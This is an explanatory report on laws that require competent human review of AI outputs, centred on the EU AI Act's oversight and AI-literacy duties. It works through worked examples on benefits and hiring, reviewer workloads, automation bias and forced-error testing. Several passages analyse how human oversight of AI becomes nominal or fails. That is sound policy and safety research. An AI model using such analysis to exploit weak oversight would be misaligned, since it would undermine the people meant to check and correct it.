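# Laws that require competent human review of AI, and the supply of people able to do it

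## What laws that require human review assume about the reviewer

A review mandate is a legal or professional rule that a human must oversee an AI system or check its output. Legislators, regulators and professional bodies in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have applied such rules to uses of AI in which a mistake can cause someone to be misdiagnosed, lose a court case or lose an income. The reviewer is the person who does the overseeing or checking, whatever the law calls them. A mandate protects the people affected by the AI only if there are enough reviewers and they can tell a wrong output from a right one.

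### From an output to a decision

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has a guidance page on automated decision-making (ADM) called *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*. The page gives an example of software that uses a person's profile to decide, with no human involved, whether they qualify for a benefit and how much to pay them.

Suppose the law requires an official to review software recommendations on housing support, and a man applies after his employer cuts his hours. The software finds that his declared income is far below the income in his tax records and recommends refusal, with a confidence score of 92 per cent. The official has the recommendation, the form and last month's payslip on her screen. The tax record covers the previous year, when the man still worked full time, but entitlement depends on what he earns now. The file will show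 a human decision whether she spots the mismatch and awards the benefit or, with forty more cases to clear before lunch, sees the score and confirms the refusal.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists the benefits lawmakers usually hope for from a human reviewer. A person may weigh ethical considerations and social norms better than software does, may judge an unusual case better, and, working with the system, may reach better decisions than either would alone. The paper treats reducing risk, including risk to fundamental rights, as the main purpose. Accountability is another motive. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI in software security, points out that current governance rules make a named person or organisation responsible for an AI system's risks, never the system itself, so someone has to hold real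 authority over it.

Organisations often adopt such software because they expect it to decide better than their staff, but the law then makes those staff responsible for catching its mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that a person cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) quotes the passage; it was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The housing official is better placed because she can still work out a claim by hand, whereas a colleague who could not would be able to judge only whether "refuse" looked plausible.

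Mandates also differ in where they put the reviewer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a gate from a switch. At a gate, no decision comes out until the person contributes something, such as a signature. At a switch, the system runs by default and the person can stop it or change the result. The housing official works at a gate. She would be at a switch if the office let the software settle claims while she watched the queue and pulled out doubtful ones before the letters went out. A gate guarantees that a human handles every file, but Baum and Laux argue that someone who clicks "approve" without judgement oversees nothing, and that a well-prepared person at a switch may protect people better. A gate also takes up reviewers' time on every output.

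### What the reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight: the power to make a difference, adequate knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and intentions that fit the role. For questions about the supply of reviewers, it is more useful to split "adequate knowledge" into information, which the organisation or the software's developer can provide, and competence, which the reviewer must bring.

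Reviewer competence is the knowledge and skill needed to recognise when an AI output is wrong. Ghanem's standard is that the reviewer can do the task unaided. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate noticing a warning sign from interpreting it. The distinction matters in the housing case, where an official might see that the tax record and the payslip carry different dates without knowing that the date settles the claim. Gaube and colleagues add that reviewers increasingly need to understand something of how AI models behave and fail, as well as knowing the field.

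Authority is the power to change the result before it takes effect. A reviewer can have competence or authority without the other. The EDPS describes a profiling system that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this, a problem that more training in employment counselling would not have solved.

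Having time means having enough minutes per case for a competent person to do the check. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives employers specific items to check for this, including a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during review.

The information a reviewer needs includes the evidence behind the output as well as the output. The official could not have found the error from the score and a one-sentence explanation alone; she needed the payslip. The EDPS also warns that a coherent explanation can make a flawed system seem more credible.

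Reviewers should be independent in two senses. They should be organisationally independent, meaning that they do not answer to the team that builds or runs the system, or work under targets that reward agreement with it. Robodebt, an Australian scheme, matched tax data against welfare recipients' reported income from 2016 to 2019. Its staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that favoured volume. Reviewers should also be independent in their judgement, and Ghanem would have them record their own view before they see the system's output. This protects individual decisions but does less against a slower effect that Baum and Laux describe, in which long work with a system changes a reviewer's own sense of what a risky case looks like.

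Having more of one condition does not make up for lacking another. For example, an official who does not know the income rule gains little from having twice as much time.

### Nominal review and automation bias

Review is nominal when the reviewer signs off without the skill, time, information or authority to change the result. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call a closely related arrangement "fictional human oversight" and also count missing incentives among its causes. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* similarly rules out a token gesture or "rubber stamp".

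An empty approval is hard to detect from paperwork because it leaves the same record as a careful one. Kasneci and Kasneci caution that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the software may be good or the review may be a formality. To tell which, Ghanem suggests comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often the machine is wrong. Suppose the housing software errs in 2 per cent of cases, independently from one case to the next, and an official confirms 500 recommendations in a row. The chance that the batch contained no errors is about 1 in 24,000, so she has almost certainly approved at least one error. The comparison requires an error rate from a source other than the reviewers. Planting known errors among the real cases avoids that difficulty, and the EDPS includes the technique in its checklist.

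Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. An official in the housing office may accept the mistaken refusal, or she may pass a claim that carries no warning and overlook a disability supplement that the software left out. Sterz and colleagues quote a description of the automated result as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which means that people use the result instead of looking for evidence.

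Nominal review and automation bias overlap, but their remedies differ. Review is nominal when the reviewer lacks skill, time or authority, and an employer can supply some of these. Automation bias can affect even an official who has all three. Overriding the system more often is not always better, since Sterz and colleagues note that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, overrule correct outputs.

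### How a rule can specify competence

Competence is the hardest of the five conditions for a rule-maker to create by order. An employer can grant authority in a memo, but skill takes longer to develop, and the rule has to describe it in a form that others can check. The table shows six ways to describe it, with invented requirements for the housing official.

| Way of specifying competence | Invented example | What a checker can confirm | What stays open |
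|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A registered qualification in benefits assessment | Her name is on the register | Whether she can still do the work, and whether she understands the software |
| Training hours | 20 hours on the software and its known failures | She attended | What she learned |
| Number of recent cases | 300 claims assessed in the past 12 months | The case log | How well she assessed them |
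| Test of performance | Finds 90 of 100 planted errors | Her score | Whether the test resembles an ordinary working day |
| List of abilities | Can interpret the output, knows its limits, can override it | Little, until someone turns the list into a test | How much ability is enough |
| Undefined word | "Competent" | Nothing specific | Almost everything |

A recent-practice rule sets a requirement based on recent cases or hours, and its value depends on what counts as a case. If the 300 claims include those in which the official merely confirmed a recommendation, the log is proof that she was busy but little evidence of her unaided performance, meaning how well she assesses claims or detects errors without the tool. A performance test most directly measures the skill that the mandate relies on, especially when it sets a detection floor, a minimum share of specified errors that reviewers must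 catch under stated conditions. It also takes the most work, because someone has to write the test cases, agree on the right answers and keep the set up to date. Checking a register for a licence takes far less work, which may be reason enough for a rule-maker to prefer a licence even where it is weaker evidence.

There is a practical case for leaving words such as "competent" undefined, because one statute may cover a hospital, a bank and a benefits office, and no single number of hours or cases would suit all of them. But the employer must then decide what "competent" means, and learns only after a complaint whether a regulator or court agrees. Rules can also combine methods. The EU's AI Act, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, lists what an overseer must be able to do and separately calls for competent, trained staff. The ICO refers to a human with the "authority, discretion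 and competence" to alter a decision. The EDPS checklist comes closer to measurement, with an up-to-date competency matrix for each role and periodic tests of how operators decide without the system.

### Counting reviewers

If a rule requires a competent person, its effect depends partly on how many such people there are. People become experts through study, junior work and supervised practice. When this training takes years, employers cannot quickly fill a shortage by advertising jobs.

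The other part is skill, which fades without practice. An official who has spent three years confirming recommendations may keep her qualification but lose the ability to work through a difficult claim from the beginning. Gaube and colleagues describe a central dilemma in which using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it, because people practice less and lack feedback, among other causes. An office with 150 registered reviewers can therefore have fewer than 150 who could catch the error in the housing claim.

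A hypothetical sum shows the scale. Suppose the software produces 10,000 outputs a day and a proper check takes six minutes. That is 60,000 minutes, or 1,000 hours, of review every day. If each reviewer spends seven hours a day on nothing else, the office needs about 143 of them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the general condition as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. With only 100 reviewers, C is 700 hours against a load of 1,000. Either 3,000 outputs a day go unchecked, or the average check shrinks to 4.2 minutes. When the load stays above capacity, Naito argues, review becomes nominal, even if every reviewer is able and conscientious.

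The figure of 143 people depends heavily on what kind of review the law requires. The EDPS recommends a second, independent check of every case for high-stakes decisions, which would double the daily workload and raise the figure to 286. Checking one output in ten would need only 15 people, but the EDPS points out that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect and that errors in unsampled cases may go unnoticed.

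Hiring more reviewers helps less when the amount of material to review keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling a fixed workforce postpones the shortage by 2.6 years. The rates are assumed, and Naito describes the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The argument applies best where anyone can submit material and AI makes submissions easy to produce, as with patent applications. A hospital whose caseload does not depend on its software may well be able to hire enough reviewers.

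### Four questions to put to a review mandate

A rule may require reviewers from a particular profession, let the employer choose them, or require only "a human". It may require them to check each output or to supervise the system as a whole. Shortages appear sooner when fewer people qualify as reviewers and when they must review more often.

The table lists the six main ways a rule can define competence. Two rules that both use the word "qualified" can differ completely in what they require of a person.

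A licensing body, an inspector or an outside auditor might verify a reviewer's competence, or the organisation that uses the AI might vouch for its own staff. An employer with 10,000 outputs waiting for review has an incentive to find its staff competent.

If no qualified person is available, the organisation might have to stop using the AI, let decisions wait, pass the work to someone less qualified, or let the output stand unreviewed, depending on the rule. Stopping use of the AI can worsen the shortage, even though it sounds safest. If assessing a housing claim by hand takes thirty minutes, 10,000 claims a day would occupy about 715 officials, five times as many as the office needed for the review it could not staff.

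## Competent overseers for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides responsibility for competent human oversight between an AI system's provider and its deployer. Under Article 14, the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, must build it so that people can oversee it. Under Article 26(2), the deployer, which uses the system professionally, must choose people who are able to oversee it. Both duties cover high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring, border control and medical devices. Neither duty applies yet. Under an amendment made in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

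Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is on the Act's high-risk list, Annex III. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe how such a system works. It extracts facts from each CV and from the job description, a step called parsing, and turns both into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. It then scores the match, often with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

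score = (c · j) / (|c| |j|)

Here c stands for the CV and j for the job. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The software ranks the candidates by score and produces a shortlist, from which a recruiter makes the final choice.

Suppose a logistics company receives 400 applications for a job as warehouse safety manager, and its recruiter sees only the 20 that screening software scores highest. One applicant has run safety at a larger depot for eight years, but her CV has two columns. The software reads straight across them, attaches the eight years to a summer job, and ranks her 212th.

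### What the provider must build

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision that includes the 2026 amendments. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A provider can build them into the system, specify them in advance for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the CV-ranking software, a built-in measure might be a panel that shows the extracted work history beside the original CV, and a measure for the deployer might be an instruction to read a random sample of the rejected applications.

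Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable its overseers to do. Point (a) covers understanding what the system can and cannot do, and monitoring it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The recruiter would need to know that the parser handles two-column CVs badly, and perhaps that nobody has tested it on CVs in Polish.

Point (b) requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is a modest demand, since a person can know about the tendency and still give in to it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed ruptures of a knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The provider controls only some of the causes of this bias. It designs the recruiter's screen, but her employer decides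 how many CVs she has to review in a day.

Point (c) covers interpreting the output correctly. A score of 0.71 measures how similar two texts are, and a recruiter who reads it as a 71 per cent chance that the candidate would do well has misinterpreted it. Punzi and colleagues think recruiters should also understand why a candidate received a particular score, so that they can detect errors or biased reasoning and override the recommendation.

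The provider may be unable to offer that much. Punzi and colleagues examine products built on another company's general-purpose model. That company only has to give the provider high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data, while fuller documentation goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The recruiter may be unable to explain a score because neither her employer nor the software vendor has the information.

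Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide against using the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e), they must be able to halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. These functions are the easiest to build. The recruiter can move the 212th applicant onto the shortlist with one click, but she must first know that the application deserves it.

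All five points bind the provider, which must meet them only "as appropriate and proportionate". A hiring system can satisfy them even if the person overseeing it has no hiring experience.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the law firm newsletter *In Principle*, gives the example of a system that decides on pay rises. Its overseers would check only that the results stay within a set level of parity, without reviewing each decision. Baum and Laux also accept oversight without approval of each decision, but they caution that there is no settled measure of "safe enough" for judging whether an overseer's preparation worked.

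### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on camera with a large database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 mentions the overseer's competence. If only one competent person is on shift, the deployer may not act on the match.

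Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, slightly eases the requirement. The two people may come from different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications automatically. The Act does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer, although the word "separately" suggests that they may not.

The two-person requirement has a wide exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of the technology, so legislators can remove the second reviewer in many of the settings where a false match does the most harm. The ordinary duty to assign a competent overseer still applies.

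### The deployer's duty and its undefined word

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The list names training separately from competence, so a course certificate alone can hardly prove both. The provision specifies no qualification, minimum experience, test or register. Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

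Recital 73 repeats that overseers need competence, training and authority. Recital 91 adds that competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy, a general understanding of AI that Article 4 covers separately. Neither recital deals with knowledge of the field in which the overseer works, such as hiring or medicine.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, open for consultation until 23 June 2026, address the overseer's authority more than their skill. Some systems listed in Annex III can avoid high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports the Commission's position that adding a person does not exempt a system if that person cannot in fact overturn its output.

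A technical standard could supply more detail. Providers that follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the matching requirements of the Act. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a confidential working draft that had not reached public enquiry in early 2026. The European standards bodies aimed to complete their delayed drafts in the last quarter of that year. Even a finished standard may not define competence for the recruiter's employer, because the draft implements Articles 12 to 14, which bind providers, and the duty to select competent people is in Article 26.

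The provider's instructions may be a better place to define competence. Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow them, and Article 14(3) allows providers to identify measures for deployers to implement. A provider could state that only recruiters who have two years' experience in the relevant trade and have passed an annual test should oversee the ranking. But it has little commercial reason to do so, since each condition reduces the number of companies that can buy the product.

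Article 26(2) has no separate rule on maintaining skill. Arguably it does not need one, because overseers must "have" the necessary competence, and a recruiter who has lost it no longer qualifies. But the Act sets no interval for retesting, so her employer may never find out.

If a deployer cannot find anyone competent, it cannot meet its duty to assign oversight, and on a strict reading it is not allowed to use the system. Article 26 has no exception for shortages and no order of priority for assigning scarce staff. The deployer first judges whether someone is competent, but the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act could later disagree. These authorities have not yet made any decisions under Article 26(2) that could serve as guidance, because the duty does not yet apply.

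### What the Spanish supervisor advises

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a more detailed, non-binding guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025, revised 10 December). The guide grew out of a Spanish pilot in which companies worked through the Act's requirements with advisers and prospective regulators.

AESIA's most useful idea is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds a function that produces some deliberately wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before release and as a training exercise to see whether overseers notice the errors and can correct them. In one of AESIA's examples, software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. In another, software proposes a payment that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to correct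 it.

AESIA would plant errors only in test environments, because an error planted in live use could cause a real one. The EDPS checklist includes planting known errors among real cases. AESIA's approach is safer for patients and claimants, but overseers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

The agency also advises deployers to evaluate overseers after training, to keep evaluating them, and to pay special attention when a new version changes the data or the model. In the recruiter's case, an update that adds a language or replaces the parser would be a reason to test her again. AESIA expects overseers to be properly trained in the business process that the system supports, which comes closer to requiring knowledge of the field than the Act's text does.

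AESIA is stricter than Baum and Laux about how often a person must step in. It usually recommends that someone validate each action of a high-risk system, even when the volume is high. It does not particularly recommend supervision after the fact, because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. A hiring department with thousands of applications would need many more competent recruiters to follow this advice, and the guide does not explain where they would come from.

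AESIA sets no pass mark, number of test cases, retest interval or professional qualification. For forced errors, its list of suggested documents includes only the provider's manuals that describe the function, and a deployer could assemble every document on the list without including any overseer's test results.

### What would prove the recruiter competent

The logistics company could start by looking at the recruiter's career. Ten years in hiring would be good evidence that she can read a CV, but perhaps not that she can tell a strong safety manager from a weak one. A certificate from the vendor's course would show that she had heard about the parser's weaknesses.

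The company could also use the system's logs to check how often she changes a shortlist and whether her changes were right. AESIA advises recording both what the system proposed and what the person finally did. But the logs wouldn't show the mistake in the 212th application, because she never opened it. Someone who reviews only the shortlist can catch a weak candidate whom the software scored too high, but can't catch a strong candidate who was left off because the software scored them too low.

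Reading all 380 rejected applications at three minutes each would take the recruiter 19 hours, while reading a random 40 would take two. If the software wrongly excluded eight good candidates, there is about a 41 per cent chance that her sample would include none of them, even if she never misjudges a CV. Her employer could then blame her lack of skill for a failure caused by the size of the sample. Gaube and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as depending on whether errors are detectable and interventions work, as well as on the overseer's ability.

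A good test could therefore begin with the recruiter assessing thirty applications without the software, and experienced warehouse managers judging her choices. She could then use the software in forced-error mode, with errors both on the shortlist and among the rejected applications. The tester should count her false alarms as well as the errors she finds, because a recruiter who rejected every score would find every error but be useless as a reviewer.

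This would still leave out discrimination. If the software gives women slightly lower scores, each score may look reasonable on its own, and the recruiter could see the pattern only in figures for hundreds of applicants. Finding it requires some knowledge of statistics as well as experience in hiring. AESIA suggests a multidisciplinary group that includes managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, which suits this task better than one competent person working alone.

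Punzi and colleagues produced a compliance toolkit for high-risk AI systems with 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions. It is for providers and covers Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of technical documents, so it does not cover the deployer's duty under Article 26(2). One question is about how the provider chose the people who label its test data, including their expertise in the field. An employer could usefully ask the same about the people who will oversee the finished product.

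### Checklists and tests with real overseers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor might establish that oversight works. The auditor can use a checklist to confirm that certain things are in place, or use empirical testing, in which overseers work with the system for a set time while someone records whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. The table applies both methods to the recruiter. The checklist items on training, bias and the stop button follow examples in the paper, and the other entries are illustrations.

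| Ability in Article 14(4) | Possible checklist item | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the system's limits | She has had adequate training on them | She looks for misread CVs in a batch of 50 |
| Awareness of automation bias | Someone has made her aware of it | She assesses similar applications with right and wrong scores on screen |
| Interpreting the output | The software shows an explanation with each score | She explains surprising scores whose cause the tester knows |
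| Overriding | The software has an override function | She corrects a faulty shortlist before a deadline |
| Stopping | There is a stop button | She halts the system in a drill |

Checklists are cheap, and small companies can use them without hiring a psychologist. For the stop button, a checklist may be enough. But an office can tick every box without reducing any risk. Langer and colleagues also doubt that a checklist could be complete, since one could add endless items on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. But they warn that without any concrete standard, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify after the fact whatever it had done.

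Testing measures the ability itself but takes much longer. Suppose the company plants errors in 5 per cent of the test applications, to keep the test realistic, and each application takes three minutes to read. A test with 20 errors then needs 400 applications and 20 hours. If the recruiter finds 18 of the 20, her score is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. If she finds 90 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 82 to 95 per cent, but the test takes 100 hours. Any minimum score in a future rule would have to allow for this margin of error.

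Langer and colleagues also point out that test results from one setting may not carry over to another, and that nobody has settled whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new test. They add that some errors lack an agreed right answer. A tester can prove that the parser misread a date, but a ranking can be fair under one definition of fairness and unfair under another.

One proposal is to combine checklists with empirical tests, using the tests when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. This works poorly for competence because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as when every recruiter has a certificate but none can spot a misread CV. It would make more sense to use checklists for equipment and authority, and to require at least a small test of error detection wherever the overseer's judgement is the safeguard. To spread the cost, a provider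 could write one set of test cases for all its customers, who would then add some of their own.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* is more pessimistic. It argues that regulators can observe that a deployer assigned someone and provided training, but can verify that person's capability no better than a client can. This fairly describes inspections that rely on documents, but it is too strong as a general claim because a forced-error test produces evidence about capability, though incomplete and expensive.

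### Whether the overseer takes the blame

Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law at Leiden University, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a 2026 commentary on the Act. She organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports her concern that civil servants may be formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions that they lack the understanding or time to influence, which she describes as setting the human up for failure.

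An article in the JOLT Digest, the online companion to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, extends the point to liability. It uses the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system. After one of Uber's automated cars was involved in a fatal crash, the company settled with the victim's family, while the driver was charged with negligent homicide. Social workers who use predictive software risk being accused of ignoring the data if they override a prediction and a child comes to harm, or of enforcing bias if they follow a discriminatory prediction. The article concludes that regulators who require a task people cannot reliably perform are in effect requiring a breach of duty.

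The best reply is that Articles 14 and 26 impose duties on providers and deployers, and none on the individual overseer. An employer who gives the recruiter 400 applications and an hour to review them has failed to provide "the necessary support", whatever she signs. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, also makes it easier to prove a product defect in technically complex cases, and so to pursue the producer. On this view, Article 26(2) protects overseers by giving them legal grounds to demand time, training and authority.

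Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make a moral argument for a similar conclusion in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They consider agents, which are systems that carry out many steps without asking. A recruitment agent might rank candidates, book interviews and draft rejection emails so fast that checking each action would remove the benefit of automation. They propose that a responsible person set the agent's rules and limits beforehand, including when it must hand a case to a human, and revise them after inspecting the results. That person owes an explanation when things go wrong, even without being at fault, because he or she had the chance to take precautions beforehand. At the logistics company, this would more often be the head of hiring who set up the agent than the recruiter who watched it run. The head of hiring would also need a different competence, the ability to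 foresee how a rule might fail.

The reply is persuasive about who should be held responsible, but less so about who will be. The Act does not stop an employer from disciplining a recruiter, or a prosecutor from charging a driver. The Act's protection also depends on what "competence" means. Until that is defined, a deployer can produce a training certificate and argue that the recruiter was competent but careless. An overseer would be in a much stronger position with a record of realistic test results and of the hours allowed for each batch.

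Fink still sees a use for human oversight. She distinguishes roles directed at the output, the process and accountability, and thinks oversight works best when its goals are clear in advance and suit what people do well. In her view, people are poor at checking whether algorithms are accurate, but they can give those affected the hearing they are entitled to. A recruiter who listens to a rejected applicant and reopens her file may help her more than one who glances at every score, since it was the applicant who knew about the eight years at the depot. This would not help people who never learn that the software misread them, so the company would still need someone who can find errors without a complaint.

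### Why the duties start in 2027 and 2028

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. For systems on the Annex III list, which includes recruitment software, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation also lets the Commission limit Article 14 and other requirements for some of these products where their own legislation protects people equally well.

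Missing standards were a large part of the reason for the delay. According to the regulation's preamble, standards, common specifications and alternative guidance were late, and so was the setting up of national authorities. Keeping the old date would therefore have put effective application at risk and raised costs. Cooley, a law firm, calls the late standards the main reason for deferring the Annex III duties. This argument is stronger for Article 14 than for Article 26(2). A vendor can reasonably want to know which interface features will satisfy a regulator before building them. An employer can find out whether its recruiters recognise a CV the system has misread without a European standard, although it depends on the vendor for instructions and, if it follows AESIA's advice, for a forced-error mode.

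A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. CV-ranking software on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain outside Article 14 for years if its design stayed the same, though a vendor that regularly replaces the underlying model may lose the exemption quickly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Cooley.

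## The AI literacy duty and its weakening in 2026

The AI Act's duty to appoint competent overseers does not start until December 2027, but its duty on staff AI literacy, in Article 4, has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The duty covers providers and deployers of every kind of AI system, from a bank's system for scoring loan applicants to a chatbot that a bakery uses to write advertisements. The EU weakened the duty in July 2026, about a week before national authorities were due to start enforcing it.

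### The two versions of Article 4

The European Commission's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025) reproduces the original wording of the duty. Providers and deployers had to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent", that their staff and others who operated AI for them, such as contractors, had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They had to consider what these people already knew, where they would use the AI, and whom it would affect.

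Since 27 July 2026, the European Union's amending regulation has required providers and deployers only to adopt measures that "support the development of AI literacy" among these people. Providers and deployers must still consider the same circumstances, but the regulation specifies that they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

| | Original, from 2 February 2025 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final text, from 27 July 2026 |
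|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the main duty | Providers and deployers | The Commission and member states | Providers and deployers |
| What they must do | Take measures to ensure literacy | Encourage providers and deployers to take measures | Take measures to support the development of literacy |
| Level of literacy | "Sufficient", to their best extent | "Sufficient", as a goal to encourage | No specific level for any individual |

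Some law-firm summaries can mislead readers about who owes the duty and how strong it is. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) correctly said the Commission's proposal would end companies' legal obligation, but the proposal did not become law in that form. Steptoe, writing after the amendment, correctly says that providers and deployers owe the duty, but still describes it as taking measures to "ensure" adequate literacy, a verb the legislators removed.

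Neither version required a firm to achieve a result, since the phrase "to their best extent" in the original text already allowed for failure. The amendment mainly changes what an authority can argue. Suppose a bank shows its lending staff a 20-minute video about chatbots and then gives them a credit-scoring system. Under the original text, an authority could have made the most direct objection, that the video left staff without a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now it would have to argue that the video did not support the development of literacy, or that the bank ignored how its staff would use the system and whom the scores would affect. The second argument might well succeed.

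### From the proposal to the compromise

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November, called the literacy duty "unspecified" in its explanatory memorandum. The Commission wanted to replace it with a duty on itself and the member states to promote literacy. In slides for the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, the Commission added that the duty's vagueness caused concern and that compliance was very expensive for small businesses with limited legal resources.

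The Council's presidency at first kept the Commission's approach. The Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 12 February, would have the Commission and member states encourage firms to provide AI literacy. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act, would recommend common objectives. The European Parliament instead proposed keeping the obligation on providers and deployers but making it proportionate to their activity, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

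The negotiators reached a provisional agreement in May. Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June (Council of the European Union, 2026). Parliament had kept the duty on firms, and the Board's recommendations remained from the Council's draft. The new sentence on individual levels answered much of the complaint that the standard was unclear. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a notice from a German learning platform, welcomed the outcome as a pragmatic adjustment.

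### The arguments for relaxing the duty and for keeping it

The regulation's preamble gives two main reasons for the change: a strict obligation to ensure sufficient literacy would not suit every type of provider and deployer, and it would place an extra burden on smaller firms in particular. The presidency's draft had more bluntly called the duty ineffective and a "one-size-fits-all solution".

The first reason is weak as a criticism of the original text, which already required firms to adapt their measures to their staff and the context. *AI Literacy*, the European Commission's questions and answers on the original version, also rejected a single format for training. At a minimum, firms had to give staff a general understanding of AI, consider their own role as provider or deployer, consider the risks of their systems, and base their measures on that analysis. They did not have to test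 anyone or obtain certificates, and could keep an internal record of training. Staff who used ChatGPT to write advertisements had to know about risks such as hallucination (invented output).

The cost argument is stronger, because a small firm may have to pay for advice on what "sufficient" means even if the training is cheap. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that changing the literacy duty would save businesses €222.75 million. That is just over half of the maximum annual saving the Commission expected from its AI Act amendments, €429.5 million. But the estimate was for a proposal that removed the duty from firms entirely, so the version that became law will presumably save less. Some of the saving may also come from giving staff less training.

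The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the cost estimates for the wider package as simplistic and one-sided. The Commission had not carried out a separate impact assessment because it said its amendments were technical and left no policy options to compare meaningfully. This was wrong for literacy, at least, since Parliament proposed a proportionate duty instead of removing it, and the final text is a third option.

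Niestadt also reports that small and medium-sized firms responding to the Commission's call for evidence asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than legal changes. Telecommunications groups supported the Commission's literacy proposal. The EU's data protection authorities and the consumer organisation BEUC opposed it, and the Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted to keep the obligation to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. ACT, a technology trade association, took a middle position in its *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026). It preferred practical training resources to an ill-defined duty, but argued that EU support should not replace firms' responsibility for understanding their own technology.

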